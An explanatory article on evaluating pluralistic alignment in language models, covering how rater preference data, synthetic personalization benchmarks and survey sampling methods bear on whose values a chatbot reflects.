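# Building evaluations of pluralistic alignment that reflect real human value diversity

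## What pluralistic alignment asks for and why its tests depend on who is sampled

Pluralistic alignment aims to make an AI system serve or represent people with differing values instead of a single averaged preference. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out the definitions that later researchers have mostly adopted. They argued that people vary widely in what they want from a model, even on a single prompt, while standard training methods fit the model to an "average" preference and treat the variation as noise.

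To show that a model is pluralistic, a tester has to compare its answers with people's views, so the result depends on which people the tester asked. A test built on the answers of 500 young city-dwellers measures how well a model suits that group. Alignment researchers have given this problem little attention. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They add that researchers in this field rarely discuss whose values a system should follow. Survey researchers, by contrast, have worked for decades on how a few thousand people can represent a country.

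### From raters' choices to a reward model

Developers bring human judgment into chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect preference data and train a second model, the reward model, on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

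Preference data come from raters, who read a prompt and two candidate responses and mark which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce the answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, even when the scale had eight points. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that response to the other one shown; both may be poor. Companies tend to buy such data from vendors, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. The textbook's open questions include who does the rating and how many people are needed to represent a population suitably.

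The reward model gives each response a score, r. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

This formula does not identify the rater. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, whether all 100 people waver, each choosing A seven times in ten, or 70 firmly want A and 30 firmly want B. If everyone wavers, the votes for B are noise and a second round would put different people in the minority, whereas 30 people who firmly want B would choose it every time. The pooled data look the same either way, and training pushes the chatbot towards A for all users.

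Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it shapes the answers but is not given to the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose a great deal. This happens because a comparison records which response won but not how much the choice mattered to the rater. They prove that fitting a reward model in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from other content and 20% gain 10 units from the grant information.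 The grant information is then worth 2 units per user on average and the other content 0.8, but the grant information loses 80% of comparisons and gets the lower score.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three responses in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Three equal groups of raters could produce it if one group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each group's preferences are consistent, but two-thirds of the pool prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Fitting each majority requires a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, and adding the three gaps means A's score would have to be 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible.

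*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how much disagreement in real preference data is noise, using two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When the researchers coded a sample of these cases by hand, errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of MultiPref cases and 24% of HelpSteer2 cases. Most of the rest stemmed from unclear prompts or taste. Standard reward models nonetheless predicted about as decisive a winner on divided pairs as on agreed ones. However, length was a cause of disagreement in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. People who disagree about how long an answer should be may share every moral and political view, so ordinary preference data provide little evidence about values.

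Other researchers still treat disagreement as noise to remove. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that close to 50% of the labels in the worst public preference datasets are noisy. Some of that is surely carelessness, but with few raters per item nobody can tell carelessness from real disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three raters per post, concedes that a 2–1 split could reflect a different threshold for offence or one person misreading the post. Separating the two takes more raters per item, repeated judgments from the same people, and some record of who they are.

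### Three kinds of pluralism, one question

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets to show how the three aims of pluralistic alignment differ.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of views people hold. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model would present the case for expanding car-free streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A tester therefore needs a list of positions that people in the population hold or regard as defensible, and a record of who supplied and approved them.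 The model can fail by omitting a position on the list or by adding one that nobody holds. The bar for "reasonable" is hard to set, because if it is too low, the model gives fringe positions a false balance with common ones.

Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason from that priority and stick to it. Judges can check the response against the perspective when it is a principle like this one. But if the model is asked to speak for a group of people ("answer as residents with limited mobility would"), the tester needs answers from a sample of that group, since otherwise a stereotype would pass. Wu and Bodhwani insist that a model can change its answer when instructed without representing the perspective faithfully.

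Distributional pluralism means matching how common each answer is in a population. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change (Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical figures), the model should give those answers in about those proportions when asked many times. Testing this requires an estimate of the shares in a named population, with its uncertainty, which is the hardest kind of evidence to get. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that for many open-ended prompts there is no frequency data. They also ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should match, a question with no obvious answer.

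A model can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A chatbot that always lists all three positions on car-free streets covers the range of opinion, but doesn't tell its user how popular each position is. Who is sampled matters for all three aims, though not equally. Leaving older residents out of a survey directly distorts the measured share of people who hold each position, but it makes the list of positions incomplete only if older residents hold a view that nobody else voiced.

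### Predicting one person and representing a population

Personalization means fitting a model to an individual user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for it because majority votes and averages suppress minority views. Researchers disagree on whether personalization counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, since the model follows one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem. Their distinction is more useful for evaluation, because showing that a model is personalized requires different evidence from showing that it is pluralistic.

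In the car-free streets example, a model that picks among the three answers at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, matches the city exactly. Yet it gives a resident their own view only 38% of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). An app that predicts the views of all 2,000 of its users perfectly is superbly personalized, but its accuracy is no evidence about residents who never installed it.

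### Samples, error and weights

A population is everyone a claim is about, and a sample is the people in it who are surveyed. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains that pollsters use samples because they cannot poll all 145 million registered voters in the United States. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, whereas people volunteer for an opt-in sample and their chances of selection are unknown.

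Two fair samples of the same city will produce slightly different results by chance. This random error shrinks as samples grow. ABC News's published polling standards give the usual formula for the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.25/n), before any adjustment for the sample's design. The margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people and 9.8 points for a subgroup of 100, which is a serious problem for measuring what minorities think.

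Bias is error that pushes in one direction, and a bigger sample does not shrink it. If the city posts its question about car-free streets on a cycling club's website, 10,000 replies will only measure the views of the club's visitors more precisely. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar problem when it compared surveys of vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. A nonprobability survey with a median of 25,000 respondents erred by 37% on average, while a designed survey with 2,700 erred by 14%. Chance alone would have shifted the estimate from a random sample of 25,000 by about 0.6 points. Both surveys overestimated vaccination, and even the smaller one was hardly accurate. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys missed the vaccination rate among adults under 60 by more than sampling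 error could explain.

A weight sets how much each respondent counts. Suppose half of a city's adults are under 45, but 80% of the respondents are. Each younger respondent then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older one 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 60% of the younger respondents and 30% of the older ones favour car-free streets, support falls from 54% without weights to 45% with them. Real adjustments can also be sizeable. In the US surveys behind *Understanding the Impact of General Vaccine Attitudes*, college graduates made up 67.2% of respondents before weighting and 59.8% after. In the city example, weighting works only to the extent that the older people who replied resemble those who did not.

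### Constructed disagreement and sampled disagreement

Machine-learning researchers who wanted to test pluralism needed users who disagree in known ways, and they often invented them. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work used synthetic splits, which simulate disagreement from features and frequencies the researchers chose. Other tests use a language model to simulate people. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that this produces a model's simulations, which may carry its stereotypes, rather than judgments from members of the communities concerned. Wu and Bodhwani add that generating many distinct personas does not show how common any of them is. An advantage of constructing users is that the tester knows the right answer exactly.

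Survey researchers look for disagreement by sampling whole populations. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for value alignment, draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. The survey's two parent programmes use trained interviewers to question people face to face, with nationally representative samples typically of at least 1,200 people. But these people answered questionnaire items, and the share of a country that agrees with a statement about authority or religion does not show which of two chatbot responses those people would prefer.

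Preference datasets with human raters fall between the two traditions because real people judge real responses, but those people are often whoever was easy to recruit. OpenStax's *How do we measure public opinion*, a chapter from an introductory textbook, cautions that one cannot extrapolate much from such convenience samples beyond the people in them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, liken building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and recommend that builders define the target population, recruit to quotas and weight the data afterwards.

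### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation that takes this advice runs in roughly the following order.

1. Decide which kind of pluralism the test is for, and whether the claim concerns individual users or a population.
2. Name the target population and the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate: for example, the share of adults living in the city who prefer response A to response B.
3. Choose the prompts, write the candidate responses and word the question. Raters cannot pick a view that no candidate expresses.
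4. Draw the sample, with its size set by the smallest group that will get a result of its own.
5. Collect the answers and keep each person's separately, along with background traits, instead of storing only the majority label. Record who did not respond.
6. Weight the respondents to known population totals.
7. Put the same questions to the model, and note the prompt format and the number of responses drawn.
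8. Score the model for each group as well as overall, with the uncertainty in the human figures carried through.
9. Report all of it. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from a US public-policy association, lists what survey users need to know: who the data should include, how the sampling worked, who is actually in the data, and what adjustments followed. Wu and Bodhwani's minimum for pluralism research adds the claimed objective, the source of the candidate responses, the way the tester obtained the model's answers, the metric, and the number of people behind every subgroup result.

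## What benchmarks with constructed disagreement can and cannot show

Researchers rely on synthetic splits, which use invented users, because fitting a model to each user takes many judgments from that user, and few datasets of real people have enough. A synthetic split is a good test of whether a method can pick up differences between users, but it provides no evidence about how often people disagree, or about what, because its builders chose both.

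### How researchers construct users

The simplest way to construct disagreement is to write opposed instructions. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built the dataset now called P-SOUPS from three pairs of them: write for an elementary school student or only for a PhD student in the field, be concise or very informative, and be friendly and witty or unfriendly. Choosing one instruction from each pair defines a user, which gives eight possible users. The researchers had a language model write candidate responses to 10,000 prompts under these instructions, then used GPT-4 to judge which response better followed a single instruction. The opposed instructions guarantee disagreement, since a response that pleases the "elementary" user displeases the "PhD" user.

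In *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) built a larger split of the same type. GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to each of 52,000 prompts. For half the prompts, one response was elementary and the other PhD-level, and for the rest, one was humorous and the other was not. Kim then created 40 simulated users in four groups of ten, one group for each combination of preferences on level and humor.

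The PersonalLLM benchmark (Zollo and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models in place of people. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with ten reward models, in which each user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1. The user's score for a response is the weighted average of the ten reward models' scores, and the user always prefers the response with the higher average. Suppose there were only two reward models, and the first scored response A at 2 and response B at 1, while the second scored A at 1 and B at 3. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score A at 1.9 and B at 1.2, and prefer A. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would score A at 1.2 and B at 2.6, and prefer B.

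Each user's weights on the reward models come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. At the smallest value that Xu and colleagues used, 0.001, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so their 100 training users amount to about ten distinct ones. Those ten differ because developers trained the reward models differently, and these differences may not resemble any differences between people.

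Xu and colleagues also made users from HelpSteer2, in which human raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each user is a random set of weights on those five ratings. The ratings come from people, but nobody in the dataset held the resulting combination of priorities. The weights can't be negative, so no user counts length or complexity against a response. The benchmark therefore leaves out readers who like short, simple answers, who are surely common.

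Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, did without text altogether in their first experiment. They drew items as random points from a normal distribution, drew a few "prototype" users the same way, and placed each simulated user either on a prototype or somewhere between them. A user at point a prefers item x to item y when x is closer:

‖f(x) − f(a)‖ < ‖f(y) − f(a)‖

The function f is a fixed transformation of the space, which the method has to learn from the users' choices. The researchers know every user's true position, so they can check whether the method found it.

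The most lifelike simulated users are personas played by a language model. For *FSPO* (2025), Singh, Hsu and colleagues generated 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, location and gender. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as retirement questions for older people. Models then listed several viewpoints on a question and wrote a response from each, and a model judged which response the persona would prefer. *PERSONA* (Castricato and colleagues, 2024), a testbed for pluralistic alignment, also uses role-played users but concentrates on values and controversial questions.

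The level of disagreement in Singh and colleagues' final data was a design choice. A persona's description often left its preference open, so early versions might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. To keep later judgments consistent, Singh and colleagues had a model pick an answer at random and add a matching line to the description. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because their method applies what it learns from one user to another.

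### Four diagnostics

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, proposed four properties to check before trusting a personalization benchmark.

- **Disagreement between people.** They count the share of comparisons on which any user differs from the others, and the share on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority.
- **Consistency within a person.** This is how reliably someone gives the same answer to the same or a similar question.
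- **Minority users.** They take the majority's choice on every item and compute how often each user agrees with it. A user who agrees less than half the time counts as a minority.
- **Room for personalization.** This is the gap between the accuracy of one shared model and the users' own consistency, since no method can predict people better than their consistency allows.

They applied the diagnostics to two synthetic datasets and to Reddit TL;DR, in which human raters compared summaries of Reddit posts.

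| | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Items with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Items where at least 30% dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Users' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency | perfect | unknown | perfect |

Each of the six users in P-SOUPS corresponds to one of its six instructions. The instructions come in opposed pairs, so there is hardly a majority, and every user agrees with it close to 50% of the time. In PersonalLLM, users disagree on most items, but usually only one or two of the eight dissent. User 8, who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, is the only clear minority in the three datasets.

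Dong and colleagues regard the lower rates in TL;DR and PersonalLLM as closer to natural disagreement. The share of items with any disagreement is a poor measure of this because it rises with the number of users. If each person independently dissented on a hypothetical 10% of items, a group of five would have some disagreement on 41% of items, a group of eight on 57%, and a group of 50 on more than 99%. Agreement with the majority is easier to compare across datasets. In TL;DR it averages about 85%, so predicting each rater perfectly could add at most about 15 points to the accuracy of a model that always predicted the majority choice, and less if some of the dissent is carelessness.

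### The amount of disagreement sets the score

These differences largely determined how useful personalization looked. Dong and colleagues trained eight kinds of reward model on each dataset, including one shared model for all users, a separate model for each user, and a "personalized RM" that learns from all users while keeping a representation of each. With the most training data, the personalized RM beat the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS (86% against 49%), by 14 on PersonalLLM (88% against 74%), and by 4 on TL;DR (68% against 64%). On TL;DR, a reward model not trained on these raters' choices scored 65%, while models trained separately on each rater scored 62%.

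The average gain from personalization depends on how much people disagree, so a gain measured on constructed disagreement is weak evidence of the gain in a real population. If two hypothetical groups of equal size disagree on every item, a shared model can satisfy only one group at a time, so it averages 50%, while a perfect personalized model scores 100%. If instead 85% of people share one set of preferences and the other 15% dissent on 20% of items, a shared model that follows the majority scores 100% for the majority and 80% for the dissenters, or 97% overall. Personalization can then raise the average by at most 3 points, although it can raise the dissenters' score by 20.

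| Hypothetical population | Shared model | Perfect personalized model | Average gain | Gain for dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, opposed on every item | 50% | 100% | 50 points | no minority |
| 15% dissent on 20% of items | 97% | 100% | 3 points | 20 points |
| The same, but each answer matches the person's settled preference only 88% of the time | 86% | 88% | 2 points | 15 points |

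An average can mislead developers who don't know how the disagreement is distributed. A benchmark built like the first row can make a method look transformative when it would barely change the average in the second population. A developer who saw only the 3-point average might drop a method that matters a great deal to one person in seven.

The minority diagnostic would also miss these dissenters, because its 50% cut-off finds only people who reject the majority's choice more often than they accept it. The dissenters agree with the majority on 80% of items, far above the cut-off, and so do all five TL;DR raters. Most real minorities probably resemble the hypothetical 15%, who side with everyone else on most questions and differ sharply on a few.

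User 8 in PersonalLLM still shows how an average can hide poor results for one user. In Dong and colleagues' breakdown by user, the shared model predicted user 8's choices 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The personalized RM had the best average of any method but reached only 57% for user 8, while a separate model trained on that user's own choices reached 71%. GPO did best for user 8, at 81%, but its average was about the same as the shared model's.

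### Users who never change their minds

Constructed users usually answer according to a fixed rule, which is a formula in *PersonalLLM* and the HelpSteer2 split and a prompt in role-play. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a study of robot assistants, gives an extreme example. Its prompt instructs Claude Opus 4.6 to treat the supplied profile as its complete set of preferences and not to invent others. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of their own repairs by asking GPT-4o for the same persona's judgment ten times. The average entropy of the answers, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. For a choice between two responses, that is like going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

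People are much less regular. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on the reliability that psychologists look for in questionnaires. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) measured consistency more directly in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked with four models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the four models. The top-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, even though people gave both answers in the same sitting.

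Across the full rankings, the correlation between the two answers (Kendall's τ) was 0.57. Ignoring ties, people put about 79% of pairs in the same order both times. If each answer independently matches a settled preference with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 79% agreement implies a p of about 0.88. So a model that knew everyone's settled preferences would predict only about 88% of their choices, the figure in the last row of the hypothetical table. This is a rough ceiling, since ratings and rankings are different tasks and some pairs are much closer than others. The 96% accuracy that Xu and colleagues achieved on PersonalLLM's users is above it.

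Researchers can add noise to a benchmark by flipping some of its labels. When Xu and colleagues did this to HelpSteer2's constructed users, accuracy fell for both methods they compared. In a later experiment, they flipped 20% of PersonalLLM's labels because results on the clean version were already too high to show further improvement. Random flips make a benchmark harder, but they are a crude imitation of human inconsistency because they are as likely to change easy choices as hard ones. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people waver more when two responses are similar or when they have no strong view on the subject.

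### The "real" users of Reddit TL;DR

Researchers often use TL;DR as the realistic counterpart to synthetic splits. Its judgments come from people, but Dong and colleagues chose as their five users the raters who contributed the most annotations. These raters are not a random sample, and even a random sample of five people would have a 44% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 15% of the population.

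The original project also discouraged disagreement. *PAL* (Chen et al.) points out that the project's raters followed a strict rubric and that the organizers kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers' answers. Raters who apply somebody else's criteria reveal little about their own preferences. Low disagreement in TL;DR is therefore weak evidence that people want the same things from a summary, let alone from a chatbot discussing religion or politics.

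Different researchers also select different "users" from the same data. Kim kept 34 raters who appeared in every part of the dataset and had at least 100 judgments. Xu and colleagues used 40, half for training and half to test how well methods adapt to new users. The apparent benefit of modelling differences between raters varies too. When Chen and colleagues modelled five types of rater instead of one, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 59.7%. Xu and colleagues' method beat a single shared model by about 7 points, but it also learned from a large pool of unlabelled responses, so not all of that gain comes from personalization.

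### What a known right answer makes possible

Despite these limits, constructed users can make it easier to tell why a method fails. When a method fails to improve predictions for real raters, the method may be poor, the raters may agree with each other, or their answers may be too noisy to learn from. In P-SOUPS the disagreement is total and every user is consistent, so a failure has to come from the method. Dong and colleagues found that GPO and a model that received the user's ID with each prompt stayed at 49–51% accuracy on P-SOUPS, however much data they had. GPO reached 83% accuracy on PersonalLLM with 30 comparisons from a new user, so it evidently handles moderate disagreement but not direct opposition.

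When the groups are known, researchers can also check what a method has learned. Kim's automatic clustering of the 40 simulated users recovered the four true groups exactly when set to four clusters. It merged some groups when set to three and split some when set to five. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the method identified the true number of user types more reliably as it saw more choices per user. With too few choices per user, modelling several types did worse than assuming one, which matters for anyone planning to collect real data. The simulations needed little computing, with a typical experiment taking under two hours on consumer graphics cards.

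Constructed disagreement also makes side effects easier to study. Dong and colleagues measured a "personalization tax" by testing reward models on safety and reasoning before and after fitting them to users. On P-SOUPS, training a separate model for each user cut the safety score from 92% to 82% and the reasoning score from 84% to 77%. But the shared model, which involved no personalization, fell further, to 70% and 58%. Much of the drop may therefore come from training on strange preferences, such as preferring unfriendly answers, and a test on real users might find a smaller drop.

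The ranking of methods is harder to generalize from constructed users to real ones. Before any training on individual users' data, a shared model scored about 50% in Kim's synthetic split, below the separate models for each cluster, because it had to fit opposed groups at once. With the real TL;DR raters, the shared model was already ahead at that stage. After a little extra training on each user's own data, it led in both cases. Someone who tested only the constructed users and skipped that extra training would have picked the wrong design for the real ones.

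### Evidence of transfer to people

Singh and colleagues make the best case that training on constructed users can help real ones. They recruited 50 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, with equal numbers of men and women and an even spread across continents. Each participant first chose between pairs of responses, and a model trained only on synthetic personas used those choices to tailor its answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred the tailored answers to those of the untrained base model 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on the same data by simple imitation 72% of the time. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance test treated several answers from the same person as independent.

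With simulated users, the method had beaten the base model 83% of the time, so a bit more than half of its advantage over the 50% expected by chance remained with real people. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from tailoring, because the human comparison did not include IPO, the underlying training method, which on its own beat the base model 72% of the time with simulated users. The researchers also deliberately excluded questions about values and limited the study to recommendations, such as travel advice. The result supports transfer to real people for everyday tastes, but the study did not test moral or political disagreement.

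Kirk and colleagues did separate the effect of tailoring from that of ordinary training, with far more people. They compared a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings with one that also learned a representation of each participant. Given one response from each of four models, participants chose the individually tailored model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the untrained base model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%. The tailored model scored only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on the 100-point scale. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, and knowing the individual added little. This roughly matches the second row of the hypothetical table, though Kirk and colleagues did not report whether a minority gained much more than the average.

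*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared AI preferences with user engagement on a real platform and found a much less encouraging result. A predictor trained on real answers ranked synthetic ones fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). A predictor trained on synthetic answers ranked other synthetic answers almost perfectly, at 0.95, but its correlation with the ranking of real answers was −0.07. Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people prefer, and the experiment concerned general appeal rather than differences between users. Even so, it shows that a predictor can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and have no predictive value on real data.

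### Realistic responses and realistic users

A benchmark can have realistic text, realistic people, both or neither. Xu and colleagues chose their four benchmarks to distinguish these cases. In addition to the three already described, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two chatbots' replies. The accuracies below are for users whose choices were in the training data.

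| Benchmark | Responses | Users | Ready-made reward model | One shared model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | synthetic | reward-model mixtures | 81.6% | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | rated by people | random weights on ratings | 67.0% | 63.0% | 71.6% |
| Reddit TL;DR | summaries | real raters | 64.5% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | chatbot replies | real visitors | 80.3% | 80.3% | 83.0% |

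HelpSteer2 is the benchmark most likely to mislead, because it looks grounded in people. Human raters scored its text, but the researchers invented the priorities that divide its users. The method's lead over the better of the two unpersonalized models is smallest on Chatbot Arena, at 2.7 points, and its accuracy there has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. Arena is also the only one of the four benchmarks in which people judged answers to their own questions. The smaller lead could reflect real agreement, noisy votes, or the small amount of data per person (25 comparisons), and these results cannot separate the three.

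Real users are not necessarily representative either. To have enough votes per person, Xu and colleagues kept only the 38 Arena visitors with at least 25 comparisons available for training. Those 38 are enthusiasts who repeatedly visited a chatbot-testing site. Language models that imitate users have a different bias. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models drift towards a cheerful average person and lose individual differences.

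### Claims that fit the evidence

A synthetic split can support the claim that a method recovers a certain kind of difference from a certain number of choices per user at a certain level of noise. For example, if the split is between people who want simple answers and people who want technical ones, a developer could fairly conclude that the method separates the two groups correctly with 50 comparisons per user. A split can also support the claim that a method fails even when users are consistent and flatly opposed. Developers can also report how a constructed minority fared, provided they show that group's result next to the average.

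A benchmark with synthetic disagreement cannot show that a method serves a diverse public. That depends on what people disagree about, how many hold each view and how firmly they hold it, all of which the benchmark's builder chooses. Kim's four groups, for example, have ten members each because that was convenient, so no result on them can show that a model gives each answer as often as a population does, which distributional pluralism requires. The builder also writes the list of views, so a test of Overton pluralism cannot detect when a model omits a view the builder never thought of. Synthetic splits are most informative about steerable pluralism, where they can show that a model follows a stated preference. Finding out whether people who hold that preference would recognize it in the model's answer requires asking them.

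Researchers can combine survey data with constructed disagreement. If a survey found that 15% of a country's adults dissent on about 20% of prompts, a researcher could build a split with those proportions, add a realistic amount of inconsistency, and check whether a method detects the dissenters and how many choices it needs from each. Most existing benchmarks test methods on constructed splits without using survey data to set the proportions.

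## How paid online raters differ from the populations they stand for

The people whose judgments shaped early chatbots were few, and most were paid online workers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all the researchers hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks), the freelancing site Upwork, or data companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Most projects used fewer than 100 people, overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts or judging the results.

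A few people did most of the rating. In a dataset that Anthropic collected in 2022, 20 raters gave 80% of the feedback, and in a 2021 project at OpenAI, five raters gave half of it. The number of ratings in such a dataset is a poor guide to how many people's views it reflects, because 1,000 judgments from one rater on a question of values are still one person's opinion. A standard formula converts each rater's share of the work, w, into the number of equal contributors who would be as informative:

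effective number of raters = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

If the 20 Anthropic raters contributed equally to their 80% of the data, each supplied 4%, and their squared shares sum to 20 × 0.04², or 0.032. The inverse of that sum is about 31, so on a question that each rater always answers the same way, the dataset was equivalent to one from at most 31 equal contributors, and fewer if the split was uneven. The same calculation for OpenAI's five main raters gives at most 20. These raters were not randomly sampled from any population, and even a random sample of 31 people has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

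Those figures are now four or five years old, and AI companies may hire quite differently today. Outsiders have had trouble finding out because researchers seldom describe their raters. Kirk, Bean and colleagues found solid documentation, such as a demographic breakdown, in only nine of the 50 papers. Smart and colleagues report that 77% of the value-alignment papers that used human rater pools did not state the pool's size, but that figure is doubtful. They also count 29 papers that did state it. If those were the other 23%, there would be 126 papers in total, but they read only 94. Their annotators agreed on this item only 64% of the time, barely better than chance. It is safer to conclude that fewer than a third of the 94 papers stated a size, though some of the others may have used no human raters.

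### Religion on Mechanical Turk

Social scientists also recruit heavily on Mechanical Turk, and they have checked how its workers differ from other Americans. Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016), in *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, compared about 2,000 workers with respondents to the 2012 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey that uses probability samples. Over 40% of the workers were atheist or agnostic, compared with 10% of the ANES respondents, and 29.4% attended religious services, compared with 54.9%. Controlling for background traits shrank some of the differences between the samples but not others.

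A gap in religion this wide can change which response the majority prefers. Suppose a chatbot is asked about assisted dying, and 70% of atheists and agnostics prefer response A, compared with 40% of everyone else. Response A would be preferred by 52% of a rater pool that is 40% atheist or agnostic, but by only 43% of a population that is 10% atheist or agnostic. A developer who trained on the pool's majority would choose the response that most of the population likes less, even if every rater answered honestly and carefully.

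The make-up of a sample can also hide an effect. Americans in a nationally representative sample opposed abortion more if an interviewer first asked them what God thinks about it. Among 446 Mechanical Turk workers, 45% of whom said they were not religious, asking about God first made no detectable difference. The effect returned among 534 people from Prime Panels, a service that draws on many commercial market-research panels and whose members are more religious.

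Commercial panels have a different weakness. Before that experiment, everyone took a short vocabulary test designed to catch people who were careless or did not understand English well. About 6% of the Mechanical Turk workers failed it, against 32% of the people from Prime Panels. The Turk workers also had more experience as research subjects: 79% had already seen a well-known set of trick puzzles used in the study, compared with 19% of the panel members who passed the vocabulary test. Heavy users of a platform may give consistent data because answering questionnaires is something like a job for them, but that is also a reason to doubt that they resemble people who never answer questionnaires.

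### Prolific and attitudes to AI

Many AI researchers now recruit participants on Prolific. They can choose its "Representative Sample" option, which fills quotas for traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, tested how much this helps. In late 2024 they gave the same survey about the moral and social standing of AI to 1,510 Americans recruited with that option and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other commercial panels. Both samples were close to the census on age and sex, but they differed in other ways.

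| | Commercial panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| No experience of AI from a list of five | 48% | 16% |
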